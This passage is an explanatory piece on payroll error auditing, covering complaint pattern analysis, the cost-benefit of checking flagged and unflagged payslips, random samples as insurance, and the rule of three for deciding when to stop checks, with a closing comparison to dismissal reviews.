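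Complaints can reveal errors that both kinds of check miss, if someone groups them. Each correction should be recorded with the pay rule, the site and the date the error began, and several corrections under one rule should trigger an investigation of that rule. Suppose the hospital has 200 pay rules, each of which normally produces one unrelated correction every five months. If three corrections under one rule in a month trigger an investigation, chance alone will trigger about one investigation every four months. A faulty premium that affects 400 people will pass the threshold at once if even one in 20 of them complains.

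The EU guidance recommends accessible feedback forms, clear appeals and anonymous reporting, and using the results to look for patterns. Overpayments belong in the same system, although fewer people report them. Looking for patterns in reports cannot reveal errors that nobody notices, so an employer still needs its random sample.

### When to stop reviewing

Some checks cost more than they save. Suppose each uncorrected payroll error costs an employer and its staff an average of $400. If 0.5 per cent of payslips are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, checking one payslip saves an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × $400 = $1.20. If each check costs $3, the employer should not check every payslip.

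An organisation should still check the payslips its exception report flags. If the report lists 5 per cent of the payslips in a payroll run and these contain 60 per cent of the errors, the remaining 40 per cent of errors are in payslips the report does not list.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips | 500 | 9,500 |
| Errors | 30 | 20 |
| Value of one check | $14.40 | $0.51 |
| Cost of checking all of them | $1,500 | $28,500 |
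| Errors caught | 18 | 12 |
| Loss prevented | $7,200 | $4,800 |

Checking the flagged payslips and leaving the rest is a sensible policy, not complacency, although 32 errors will get through in each run.

But the employer only knows that the unflagged payslips contain about 20 errors because somebody has checked some of them. If it stops checking completely, it will keep using that figure after it is no longer true. Suppose a new pay agreement makes 3 per cent of the unflagged payslips wrong. One check would then be worth $7.20, and errors would cost $114,000 per run, but the exception report would look the same as before. Checking a random sample of 100 unflagged payslips would cost $300 per run and have an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one of these errors in the first run, or 97 per cent by the second.

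In a normal month, checking the same sample costs $300, finds no errors about 88 per cent of the time and prevents an average loss of only $51. The other $249 is best understood as an insurance premium. Whoever sets the budget should record that reason so that a successor looking for savings does not cut the checks because they usually find nothing.

An employer can also use the rule of three to work out how much evidence it needs before it stops routine checks on a group of payslips. At $3 a check, with a $400 loss per error and a 60 per cent detection rate, checking pays for itself only if more than 1.25 per cent of the payslips are wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is lower than that, the employer needs about 3 ÷ (0.6 × 0.0125) = 400 checks that find no errors. Those checks are out of date once the rules or the software change.

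The same calculation gives a different answer for dismissals. If a wrongful dismissal costs someone $20,000 and a proper review costs $30, reviewing is worthwhile if more than one proposed dismissal in 400 is wrong. To show that the rate is lower, an employer would need to complete about 2,000 reviews without finding a mistake, and few employers dismiss enough people to do that before the software or the rules change.
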